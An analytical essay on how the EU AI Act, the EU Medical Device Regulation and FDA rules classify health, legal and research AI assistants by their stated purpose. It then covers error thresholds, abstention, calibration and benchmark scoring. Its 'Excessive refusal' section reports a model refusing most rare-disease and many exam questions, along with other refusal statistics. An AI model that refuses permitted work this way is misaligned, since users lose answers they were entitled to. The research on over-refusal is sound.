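Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. If a company intends its crisis chatbot only for adults, a 15-year-old who writes to it is misusing it in this sense, though the term implies no blame. The company must evaluate the risks of such use, and Article 9 separately requires it to consider whether the system could harm children and other vulnerable people.

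Foreseeable misuse adds duties only for a system that is already high-risk. In its draft, the European Commission writes that a system whose purpose includes none of the uses in Annex III "cannot be classified as high-risk" by that route. A company could therefore describe its general assistant narrowly, know that many people ask it about emergencies, and still have no duty under Article 9 to prepare for them. By contrast, EU product liability law requires a court to consider foreseeable use, whatever purpose the maker stated.

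### General assistants and paragraph 12

Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines, which the Commission published on 19 May 2026, would make that strategy harder. If a provider's materials present a system as suitable for almost any task and don't consistently rule out high-risk ones, the system's intended purpose "will be deemed" to include those high-risk tasks, particularly if the system can perform them and people will foreseeably try them.

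Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service doesn't help a provider whose examples or marketing promote them. The European Commission wants providers to describe any limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" across all their materials. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis would therefore do little to exclude that use if the rest of the launch announcement encouraged it.

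Vague advertising helps sellers under American advertising law but would hurt them under paragraph 12. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra for all the work businesses need to get done, which includes screening job applicants, a use that Annex III lists as high-risk. Under paragraph 12, OpenAI would have to exclude such uses consistently or meet the duties for high-risk systems.

A provider can also show a system's purpose by having it decline certain requests. Annex III includes systems intended to influence how people vote. The draft guidelines exclude a general-purpose chatbot with sufficient safeguards, such as a clear reply that it can't give voting advice. A company might try the same approach to emergencies by training its assistant never to judge how urgent symptoms are. That would be bad for the man with chest pain, who needs that judgement, unless the assistant at least told him to call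 an ambulance.

Law firms that advise businesses have mostly objected to the burden. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) describes paragraph 12 as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, which "may set a high bar" for providers. The firm points out that many providers advertise general products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. It also assumes that users define the purpose of a multi-purpose tool, because they decide what to do with it. That fits poorly with Article 3(12), which refers to the provider's intention and materials. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption in Article 6(3) could be narrower than many providers expect.

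A better objection, based on the Act's wording, is that the Act separates intended purpose from foreseeable misuse, while paragraph 12 uses foreseeability to help decide what a provider intended. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to ban AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to a recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the ban covers both systems intended to make such images and systems that foreseeably make them and lack adequate safeguards. The legislators could evidently write a rule about foreseeable output, yet they left Annex III tied to purpose.

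This objection is persuasive only when a provider has said nothing about high-risk uses. A company that advertises its assistant for screening job applicants has stated a high-risk purpose, regardless of its terms of service, and Article 3(12) clearly supports the Commission in that case. It is much less clear that a company states a high-risk purpose by calling its assistant useful for many things.

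The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) softens paragraph 12's "will be deemed" to "may potentially be deemed", but the firm still expects the guidelines to shape how companies and regulators behave. The consultation closed on 23 July. According to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a blog post by the software vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. It does not appear to have done so by early December.

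### Medicine, law and science

The Act treats the three fields very differently. The table shows how the Act would probably apply, given the Commission's draft, to some uses a seller might advertise.

| Advertised job | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Sorting messages to a crisis service by urgency | Yes |
| Deciding which emergency department patients go first | Yes |
| Booking medical appointments | No |
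| Judging a user's symptoms at home | Depends mainly on device law |
| Suggesting precedents to a judge from the facts of a case | Yes |
| Suggesting precedents to a law firm from the same facts | No |
| Telling visitors to a court's website about deadlines | No |
| Marking work that counts towards a student's grade | Yes |
| Writing a literature review | No |

Health tools can qualify as high-risk through either medical device law or Annex III. Many cases depend on device law. Annex III covers systems that classify emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or triage emergency patients. In its draft, the European Commission gives examples of triage systems used in emergency departments, other medical institutions or emergency mental health services, and specifies that they work "without performing clinical assessment".

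A consumer health assistant that tells a man how soon to see a doctor about his chest pain resembles these systems, but it isn't part of an emergency service. Judging how serious the pain is looks very much like clinical assessment, which suggests that device law applies. If device law didn't cover the assistant either, its provider could avoid the high-risk duties, unless a regulator interpreted emergency triage broadly.

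Medical device law may also displace some of the Act's duties. The July amendment lets the Commission limit Articles 9 to 15 for certain regulated products whose own safety laws give equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and duties this covers, so makers of medical AI don't yet know exactly which accuracy rules they will face.

Whether a legal tool is high-risk depends more on who buys it than on what it does. Annex III covers AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. It also covers similar tools for arbitrators and other bodies whose decisions have legal effects for the parties. The European Commission excludes tools for the parties and their lawyers, including those that help lawyers prepare court documents. A provider that sells judges a tool for choosing relevant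 precedents must therefore meet the high-risk duties, but a provider that sells the same tool only to lawyers need not. Even for judges, an ordinary search engine for case law isn't high-risk, because it retrieves sources without drawing conclusions from them.

One reason to treat judges differently is that their mistakes bind people, whereas opposing counsel can challenge a lawyer's mistake in a motion. But somebody has to pay for that check, and a lawyer who cites an invented case may still be fined after opposing counsel finds it. The distinction is harder to defend for people without lawyers. Someone who asks an AI legal assistant whether to contest an eviction may act on the answer before any professional sees it, yet the assistant's provider usually has no duty under Article 15 to make it accurate.

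Paragraph 12 could still affect legal tools whose sellers describe them too broadly. OpenAI advertises Astra for Law for "professional legal work", a phrase that also covers judges' work. The company's focus on law firms and legal technology companies suggests a narrower purpose, but a seller in its position would be safer stating in all its materials that the product isn't for courts.

The Act gives science the least protection. Article 2(6) entirely excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Prism probably doesn't qualify, because it runs on GPT-5.2, which OpenAI also sold for other work. That makes little difference to the doctoral student with the false citation. Annex III doesn't include literature reviews, so the provider of the system that helped write the thesis wouldn't have to meet the high-risk duties. Those duties would apply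 to the provider of a system that marked the finished thesis.

Researchers often need to try unreliable systems, and the research exclusion lets them do so in the laboratory without oversight under the Act. But if it applied to a commercial research assistant, the provider would have fewer duties because it had labelled the product as specialised, whereas a specialised label in medicine can add duties.

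### When a customer becomes the provider

Customers can change a system's purpose after buying it. Suppose a clinic takes a general assistant that is not high-risk and has it decide which callers need an ambulance. That purpose is high-risk, so under Article 25 the clinic becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must test the assistant and declare its accuracy.

If the assistant was already high-risk, putting the clinic's name or trademark on it would make the clinic its provider, though a contract could leave the provider's duties with the AI company. A clinic that uses a high-risk system as its provider intended remains a deployer, with lighter duties such as following the instructions and assigning competent people to oversee the system.

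When the clinic becomes the provider, the AI company stops being the provider of the clinic's version but must help the clinic comply. Under the amended Act, the company must supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and ways the system fails, and give the clinic access for testing. The clinic needs this help because it could hardly find out on its own how often the model misses a severe asthma attack.

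The company has no such duty if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A clause in its terms might therefore leave the clinic without the documents it needs, even if the clause fails to keep the company's own assistant out of the high-risk class under paragraph 12. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that could address this problem.

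Different regulators may supervise the two versions. The AI Office, part of the Commission, has exclusive power over most systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The office would normally supervise OpenAI's own assistant, while a national authority would supervise the clinic's version.

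### The postponed timetable

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. Under the original Act, they would have applied to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. More than 110 European businesses were among those that lobbied for a two-year pause, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The delay in publishing standards helped their case because it left companies with little technical guidance on how to comply.

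European Parliament Research gives 29 May 2026 as the date the EU adopted the new regulation, but the EU's Official Journal, which is the authoritative record, dates Parliament's position to 16 June, the Council's decision to 29 June and the regulation itself to 8 July. The Official Journal published the regulation on 24 July, and it took effect three days later (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

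Some assistants may be exempt from the duties even after the new dates. The European Commission notes in its draft that the Act generally covers systems already on the market only once their design changes significantly, so an old health assistant could stay exempt if its seller left it unchanged. But if regulators count a new underlying model as a significant change, few sellers could rely on this rule for long, because they replace those models so often.

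### Using a breach in a civil claim

The Act gives injured people no right to compensation. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have linked the Act to civil claims by letting courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's breach of duty caused the harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal, so claimants have to rely on other laws.

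For physical injury, the new product liability directive is the most promising basis for a claim, because it presumes that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement. The European Commission describes the AI Act as taking "a product safety approach", which would help a claimant argue that Articles 9 and 15 contain such requirements.

Suppose the crisis chatbot tells a suicidal man that his message can wait a week, and he dies. If the company never set a threshold for missed emergencies, his family could show that it broke Article 9 without proving what threshold would have been right. If the company had tested the chatbot properly but left the results out of the instructions, the breach would help the family less, because the company could reply that the chatbot was as safe as the law required and that the missing information did not change how the chatbot answered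 him.

Claimants could also use national fault law. In Germany, for example, someone who breaks a law meant to protect individuals can be liable for the resulting harm, a rule similar to negligence per se in the United States. A German court would first have to decide whether the relevant part of the AI Act is meant to protect individuals. Even then, the Act's requirement of "an appropriate level of accuracy" would be harder to apply than a speed limit, and the judge would probably need expert evidence about what comparable systems could do.

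A company that had wrongly classed its system as low-risk would be especially exposed to liability, because it might have met none of the high-risk duties. Once those duties apply, the man with chest pain could use the company's own advertisements to argue that it sold its general assistant for emergency triage. Paragraph 12 would support him if it remains in the final guidelines, though the court would not have to follow it. The lawyer could not make a similar argument about a tool sold only to law firms, because such a tool is not high-risk and the product liability directive does not cover his fine. He would have to rely on his contract or on ordinary national fault law.

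## Intended use in medical device law

Under the AI Act, the duties that apply to a consumer health assistant depend largely on whether it is a medical device. In both Europe and the United States, that classification starts with what the maker intends the product to do. A company can sell a brain-wave recorder to psychology laboratories without clinical evidence, but before selling the same recorder for diagnosing epilepsy, it has to show that the recorder is fit for that use.

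### What a medical purpose requires in the EU

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation covers software and other products that a manufacturer intends for a listed medical purpose, such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease. Under Article 2(12), as under the AI Act, the manufacturer's own materials define the intended purpose, and for medical devices these include the label and the clinical evaluation, according to Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026).

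Rule 11 then classifies medical software mainly by the harm a bad decision could do. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Most other software is class I. On a literal reading, class III would include an assistant that tells a man with chest pain whether to call an ambulance.

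A notified body (an independent organisation authorised to assess devices) must check any device in class IIa or above before sale. Most AI devices need this check, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The manufacturer must also carry out a clinical evaluation and, under Article 61, justify the amount of clinical evidence in light of the device's intended purpose. A class III device usually needs a study on people. The maker of a triage assistant would need evidence that patients who describe their own symptoms get safe advice.

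Article 7 bans names, trademarks, pictures and text that could mislead people about a device's purpose, safety or performance. A manufacturer can break it by staying silent about a likely risk, or by suggesting uses beyond the ones it assessed. But Article 7 applies only to devices, so a company that keeps its health assistant outside the Regulation has to comply only with general consumer and advertising law.

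### Brain recorders, prescribing software and wristbands

BioSemi, a Dutch company, sold ActiveTwo, a system that records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. Researchers used it to study cognition, and BioSemi stated on its website that it was "not designed or intended to be used for diagnosis or treatment of disease". A competitor, Brain Products, had certified its own similar equipment as a medical device and argued that BioSemi must do the same, because doctors could use ActiveTwo for diagnosis regardless of the marketing. In 2012 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled for BioSemi. According to Covington's *CJEU clarifies medical device borderline* (2012), the court held that a product needs no certification as a medical device if its manufacturer did not conceive it for medical use.

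BioSemi's disclaimer is very close to the one OpenAI attaches to ChatGPT Health. But BioSemi's customers were researchers who tested healthy volunteers, so its disclaimer matched how its product was used.

Advocate General Mengozzi, the court's adviser in the case, had suggested a limit on what a manufacturer can disclaim. William Fry's *Advocate General clarifies definition of medical devices* reports Mengozzi's view that a product intended by its very nature solely for medical use is a medical device even if its maker denies it. The court did not address this limit, and it would probably not cover a health assistant that also plans meals.

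In Snitem, five years later, it was the sellers who wanted their product to count as a device. France required a national certificate for software that helps doctors prescribe drugs. The trade association Snitem and Philips France objected, because a company can sell a device with the EU's CE mark anywhere in the EU without further certification. The CJEU held in its *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* that software is a device if it checks a patient's data against the drugs a doctor is considering and flags dangerous interactions or doses, but not if it only stores, transmits or looks up information. If a program does both, only the medical modules need the CE mark.

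By that reasoning, a health assistant that explains what a potassium test measures is like a library, while one that checks a user's own potassium result against his prescriptions is much more like the French software. But the court also relied on a recital that excludes general-purpose software, even when people use it in healthcare. The 2017 Regulation has a similar recital, which a company that sells a general assistant could cite.

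Zebra Technologies had promoted blank wristbands for hospital patients with statistics about medication errors. In July 2026 the court held in Diagramm Halbach that promotional statements count only if they concern how people are to use the product, and that the product must also be objectively capable of a medical function. A blank wristband only helps staff identify the patient, so it is not a medical device.

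Sidley's *Is my product a medical device?* applies the ruling to AI and recommends checking each feature separately. Software that transcribes a consultation may be administrative, while software that ranks possible diagnoses or calculates risks is more likely to be a device.

A regulator could easily show that ChatGPT Health has a medical function, but it would be harder to show that it has a stated medical purpose. Osborne Clarke writes that a company can't take a product outside the Regulation by removing medical language. That seems to go further than the ruling, which requires a stated medical purpose as well as a medical function. But the court interprets a manufacturer's statements as their recipients would, so it could discount a disclaimer that the rest of the marketing contradicts. OpenAI avoided the issue at launch by not offering the product in the EU.

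### The FDA's rule on intended use

American law defines a device as a product "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in treating or preventing disease, as quoted in *General Wellness* (2026) by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA asks for more evidence as the risk rises. It exempts many low-risk devices from review before sale, while makers of the riskiest ones generally need clinical trials. For many devices in between, the maker must show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

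The FDA can look beyond the seller's materials to decide what a product is for. Its rule, section 801.4 (eCFR, *Meaning of intended uses*, 2021), refers to the seller's "objective intent", which the FDA may infer from advertising and statements, but also from the product's design and the circumstances in which the seller distributes it.

Those circumstances can include a use that the seller knows about but does not mention in labelling or advertising. The rule makes one exception. If the FDA has already authorised a device or exempted it from premarket notification, the agency will not conclude that the firm intends an unapproved new use "based solely on" the firm's knowledge that health care providers prescribe or use the device that way. The agency may still consider that knowledge alongside other evidence, as Minsk (2021) points out.

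This exception protects a company that makes an approved heart stent and learns that surgeons are using it in the leg. It would not protect OpenAI, because most people who ask ChatGPT about their symptoms are not health care providers. But a seller's knowledge of such use is not conclusive proof of intent, because under the rule these circumstances only "may" show intent.

The intended use can also change after the first sale. If a clinic offers a general model to patients for triage, its intentions count towards the model's intended use, and the clinic must supply labelling for the new use.

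### The guidance of January 2026

In January 2026 the FDA revised two guidance documents that affect health assistants. Its commissioner presented them as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI, according to Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). The agency did not ask for public comment first, and neither document is binding.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets a 2016 law that excludes some software for health professionals from the definition of a device. To be excluded, the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from ordinary medical information, support the professional's judgement without replacing it, and let the professional review the basis for each recommendation. The FDA doubts that professionals have time for that review in an emergency, when they also rely more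 on automated suggestions.

The exclusion doesn't apply to software for patients. The FDA says software functions that give recommendations to patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device", though it chooses not to enforce device requirements for some of them.

The guidance on general wellness covers low-risk products that encourage healthy living. The table shows how the two documents treat some examples.

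| What the software does | User | FDA's position |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests diagnoses from symptoms and laboratory values | Clinician | Not a device, or rules not enforced, if the clinician can review the basis |
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events | Clinician | Rules not enforced, on the same condition |
| Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Clinician | Device |
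| Recommends treatment or next steps | Patient | Device, though the FDA may not enforce the rules |
| Tracks sleep and exercise to help someone live well with anxiety | Consumer | Wellness product |
| Displays athletes' lactate levels, with a disclaimer against diagnosis | Consumer | Wellness product, if the values are validated |

OpenAI would struggle to present ChatGPT Health as a wellness product. The FDA excludes products from that category if their advertising, interface or functionality refers to specific diseases or prompts specific clinical action. ChatGPT Health does the first when it discusses a user's diabetes and the second when it tells a user to go to hospital.

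The wellness policy could also discourage companies from building assistants that direct users to appropriate care. A wellness product may suggest that seeing a professional could be helpful, as long as it doesn't name a disease or describe the reading as abnormal. To stay within the policy, a company would have to stop its assistant from telling the man that he might be having a heart attack and should call an ambulance.

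### Whether ChatGPT Health is a device

In May 2026, in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argued that ChatGPT Health is a device under American law. They reason that OpenAI's disclaimer can't decide the question, because the FDA may also consider the product's design and its actual use. People will predictably ask about a lingering cough or a worrying blemish to avoid the cost of a doctor, and OpenAI knows that users ask ChatGPT about their health. Martin and Peile treat the lack of guardrails against such use as a deliberate design choice, and conclude that the intended use includes diagnosing symptoms and referring people for care. One such function is enough to give the FDA authority, even if others only support a healthy lifestyle.

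The weakest part of this argument is the claim about guardrails. A company that doesn't block a use may only be tolerating it, and search engines also answer questions about coughs. The features OpenAI deliberately built are better evidence of intended use. It invited people to connect their medical records and had physicians shape the system's advice on urgency. This is awkward for OpenAI because some of its best safety work is also evidence that the product is a medical device.

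OpenAI could reply that it advertises help with understanding test results and preparing for appointments, which is closer to health education than to diagnosis. It could add that if predictable use were enough, every search engine and general assistant would be a medical device, and "intended" would mean very little. The lactate monitor in the table shows that the FDA sometimes gives weight to a disclaimer. But that monitor doesn't discuss anyone's illness, so the comparison helps OpenAI only a little.

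OpenAI's best argument concerns enforcement. Under its long-standing policy on mobile medical apps, the FDA does not intend to regulate certain low-risk functions, including symptom checkers that suggest possible conditions and when to consult a health care provider. OpenAI could say that ChatGPT Health is a better symptom checker and deserves the same treatment. This would explain why the FDA has not acted, but OpenAI would be conceding that the product may be a device. The policy is also harder to justify for a system that reads a person's records and gives personalized advice, especially one that missed emergencies in a published test.

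Martin and Peile are probably right about the features that assess symptoms or recommend what to do next. The FDA's statement about software for patients supports their conclusion more directly than the missing guardrails do. The conclusion is less convincing for a feature that only explains medical terms.

Regulators have decided much less about health chatbots. When Martin and Peile wrote, the FDA was leaving them unregulated. Its January guidance doesn't discuss them, and none of the three European rulings involved a chatbot.

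### How careful wording pays

Suppose two companies build the same triage assistant. One advertises it for recognising emergencies and spends two years on a clinical study. The other sells it as a way to "understand your health", adds a disclaimer and launches immediately. Patients ask both assistants about chest pain. If regulators look only at the stated purpose, only the company that was open about what its product does has to fund a study, and its competitor reaches the market two years earlier.

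Recent policy has done little to change this. The FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January 2026, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). Three weeks later, however, the agency still listed the international version among the policies it meant to follow. The European Commission's (2025) proposal to revise the EU's device rules still describes a device by the medical purpose its manufacturer intends.

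Regulators can remove the advantage by considering function too, as the FDA's rule already allows. But a test of function applied to whole products would turn every general assistant into a medical device, and sellers might respond by blocking health questions altogether. Under Snitem, only the medical part of a program needs certification. This is harder to apply to a chatbot, in which one model may explain a potassium result and judge chest pain in the same conversation. The seller could separate these functions by sending messages about symptoms to a version of the model that it has tested for triage and does not change without retesting.

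## From a stated purpose to an error rate and a rule for declining to answer

A seller that keeps a separate version of its model for messages about symptoms has to decide how well that version must perform before release. Negligence law requires reasonable care and the AI Act requires appropriate accuracy, but neither sets a numerical threshold. The advertised purpose helps set one because it determines which mistakes matter and how much harm they do.

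A testable standard of reasonable care for a health assistant might have two parts. When adults describe chest symptoms that competent doctors would treat as an emergency, the assistant must advise emergency care at least 99% of the time. It must also send no more than 30% of people with harmless symptoms to hospital, since otherwise a seller could meet the standard by having it send everyone.

### The threshold for answering

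Suppose a right answer is worth b to the user, a wrong one costs c, and declining counts as zero. If the system's chance of being right is p, an answer is worth on average

p × b − (1 − p) × c

This is positive when p is greater than c/(b + c), so the system should answer above that threshold and decline below it. Only the ratio of c to b matters, so the table sets b to 1.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds |
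|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

The rule for declining to answer is much older than language models. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Chow, who worked out in 1970 when a classifier should reject an item instead of risking a mistake.

A threshold also limits the error rate. If a system answers only when it has more than a 90% chance of being right, fewer than 10% of its answers will be wrong in the long run. The true rate may be much lower, because many answers will have a chance of being right well above 90%.

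The harm from a mistake depends on what the user does next. Suppose a correct reference saves the doctoral student ten minutes of searching. If he looks up every reference, a false one wastes about ten minutes, so the system should give a reference only if it is at least 50% likely to be correct. If he trusts the tool and his examiners find the false reference, he might spend 990 minutes, or about two working days, on corrections, and the threshold rises to 99%. A product's name and marketing affect how many users check its references, so they also affect how often the system should decline to answer.

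Declining can also do harm. If that harm is d, the system should answer when p exceeds (c − d)/(b + c). With b = 1 and c = 9, raising d from 0 to 2 lowers the threshold from 90% to 70%. The lower threshold might suit a tenant without a lawyer who has to respond to an eviction notice by tomorrow, since an imperfect answer may be better for her than none. For the lawyer who wants a precedent, d is close to zero because he can search a legal database himself.

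### Escalation instead of silence

Applying the second formula mechanically to chest pain gives a dangerous result. If the system declines to answer, a man having a heart attack could stay at home, so d is high. That lowers the threshold and makes the system more likely to guess. It is better to reduce d by making the system do something useful when it isn't sure.

Suppose the man's message suggests a 20% chance of a heart attack, and that missing one is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary trip to hospital. Suppose also that everyone follows the advice they get, and that half of those who get none go to hospital anyway.

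| Reply | Average cost, in unnecessary trips |
|---|---|
| Tells him to rest | 19.8 |
| Declines to discuss symptoms | 10.3 |
| Tells him to call an ambulance | 0.8 |

The figure of 99 is only an illustration, but the comparison doesn't depend much on it. At a 20% risk, calling an ambulance is better than resting if a missed heart attack is more than four times as bad as a wasted trip. With the figure of 99, the system should tell him to rest only if it is more than 99% sure that he is not having a heart attack.

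### Calibration and the habit of guessing

The rule works only if the system's confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. An overconfident system will answer when it should decline. In the psychiatric triage test, the chatbots' stated confidence was high in every emergency they missed.

Developers partly cause the problem by the way they score models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), mostly from OpenAI, compared language models to students taking an exam that gives no marks for a blank answer, so a guess can earn a point but "I don't know" can't. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit. They proposed telling the model in each question to answer only if its confidence exceeds a target t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points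 for a mistake. This is the threshold rule with b set at 1.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, journal version) shows how much scoring matters. On 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers ranks o4-mini first. If each wrong answer cancels out a right one, GPT-5-mini scores −4.8 per 100 questions and o4-mini scores −56.2. Under that rule, declining every question would score 0, which is better than either model.

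Telling a model the stakes helps less than one might expect. In February 2026, the same researchers gave these questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models generally declined more often as the stated stakes rose, but all four scored below zero when a wrong answer lost three or nine times as many points as a correct answer gained. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) found even less response in an earlier test of 11 leading models, which included medical exam questions. Those models typically declined less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, even with a stated penalty of up to 100.

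Instructions can also make a model decline too often. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4o declined to answer 47% of questions, although the instructions set the threshold at only 10%. It also cites evidence that the wording of the option to decline can matter more than the size of the penalty. A company that adds "be careful, this is medical" to its system prompt therefore can't predict the effect without testing.

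Models often have useful information about their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering under high penalties even when their own stated confidence favoured declining. Explicitly telling them to use that confidence did not solve the problem. Separate software that declined whenever the model's stated confidence fell below the threshold for answering would have scored significantly better.

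A seller can set such a threshold by collecting questions with known answers, recording the system's confidence in each reply, and working out the error rate above each possible threshold. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) adds a margin to the error rate to account for the limited sample size, then picks the threshold that lets through the most answers while keeping the total within the target. The result holds only if customers ask questions similar to those in the test. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a system calibrated on one set of trivia questions scored below zero on another. A threshold set on exam questions may fail in the same way when patients describe symptoms in their own words.

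### What each declined question buys

Developers can also train a model to decline to answer by penalising wrong answers. Mohamadi, Wang and Li did this with a small model on difficult mathematics problems. The table shows the results for three penalties, with a correct answer worth 1.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | Almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | About 6% |
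| 10 | About 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

The first six or so refusals per 100 questions were worthwhile, since they removed five errors and only one correct answer. The next 28 removed 3.5 errors but also about 25 correct answers, which is too many to lose for homework help. If a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, however, the most cautious of the three models still gives the best result.

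Mohamadi and colleagues propose a penalty of 1 for homework and 100 for medical diagnosis, the latter implying a confidence threshold of about 99%. Their own experiment suggests caution about the larger figure, because a penalty of 20 made the model decline every logic puzzle. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that a system that never answers can top a leaderboard that penalises mistakes and still be useless, so a seller should publish the share of questions declined beside the error rate.

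A company selling the same model for health and homework would want it to follow different thresholds on request, but until recently researchers had trouble training a model to do this. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) traced an earlier failure to the training method, which compared several attempts at the same question and rescaled their scores to a standard spread. In most cases the rescaling erased the difference between a large penalty and a small one, so the model couldn't learn from it. They removed the rescaling and kept the largest penalties from dominating the training.

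In one test, raising the requested accuracy from 10% to 90% led a small model to decline about 49% of questions instead of 19%. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. That is roughly 16 fewer errors and 14 fewer correct answers per 100 questions asked. Because accuracy rose but remained nine points short of the requested 90%, a seller can't advertise the requested figure as the model's actual accuracy.

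A simpler method is to ask the model twice and decline if the two answers disagree. In the February 2026 experiment, this cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% to 9% and its correct answers from 71% to 61%. The trade is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about half the benefit of a right one, which is surely true of legal citations. Declining to answer can also make scientific assistants more reliable. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested models on checking scientific claims and answering biomedical questions, and the error rate fell sharply as the researchers withheld the least confident answers.

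### Excessive refusal

All these methods try to withhold answers that are likely to be wrong, but a product can also decline questions it would have answered correctly. An extreme recent example comes from medicine. In July 2026, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable public model, in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*. It refused 17.4% of questions in the style of American medical licensing exams and 99.4% of requests to suggest rare diseases from a patient's symptoms. GPT-5 and two older Claude models refused almost none.

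Fable 5 was right on 96.6% of the exam questions it answered. If refusals count as failures, its score falls to 79.7%, the lowest of the four models. The other three models all correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 failed or refused, so most of those questions were not especially hard.

These refusals seem to come from a filter reacting to the topic rather than from doubt about the answer. About 92% of the refused exam questions concerned basic science, and many refusals in the study were empty text. Anthropic's documentation described a fallback to an older model for blocked requests, but Okonkwo and colleagues found no sign of it in 1,945 refusals. The fallback would have helped because it is a form of escalation.

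Refusal on this scale is unusual. *HealMed* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 explicitly refused 0.06% of open-ended medical questions and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. GPT-4o refused 0.44% overall but 2% in Zulu, so an average can hide worse service for one group of users. Refusals were more common in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), where 72 models refused an average of 11.9% of harmless instructions and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%.

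*Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), which draws on the views of users and mental health professionals, warns that refusals can add to someone's distress or discourage them from seeking care. A system that declines to discuss suicidal thoughts should at least tell the person whom to call.

### How often answers carry a disclaimer

Two studies seem to disagree about medical disclaimers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models released from 2022 to 2025. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models. Across all years, the share was 4.8% for questions about emergencies. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, found that 97% of 908 answers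 to real patients' questions advised seeing a professional.

The two studies counted different things. Sharma and colleagues counted statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice" but left out advice to see a doctor, which Reis and colleagues included. So models have largely stopped describing their own limits, but they still tell people to see a doctor. For the man with chest pain, that advice is more useful than a disclaimer.

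But users learn little from a referral that appears in nearly every answer. About a third of the questions Reis and colleagues used were suitable for self-care. The urgency of the referral is more informative. All four models gave stronger advice for more urgent cases, but GPT-4o told patients to seek help urgently in only 23 of its 227 answers, two of them about minor problems. The raters had judged 40 of the questions highly urgent, so at least 19 of those got weaker advice, though some of these patients may have needed only a prompt appointment.

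Disclaimers can also vary for reasons unrelated to risk. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of advice on back pain, 82.8% of answers to text questions carried a disclaimer, compared with 28% of answers to questions that included images. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* found almost no relationship between how often DeepSeek R1 added a disclaimer and how often its advice was potentially harmful, so users could not have relied on the disclaimer to identify dangerous advice.

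### Choosing a benchmark

A measured error rate means little without something to compare it with. Suppose a health assistant misses 40 of every 1,000 emergencies that users describe to it. This figure and the others in the table are invented.

| Benchmark | Emergencies missed per 1,000 | Verdict on the assistant |
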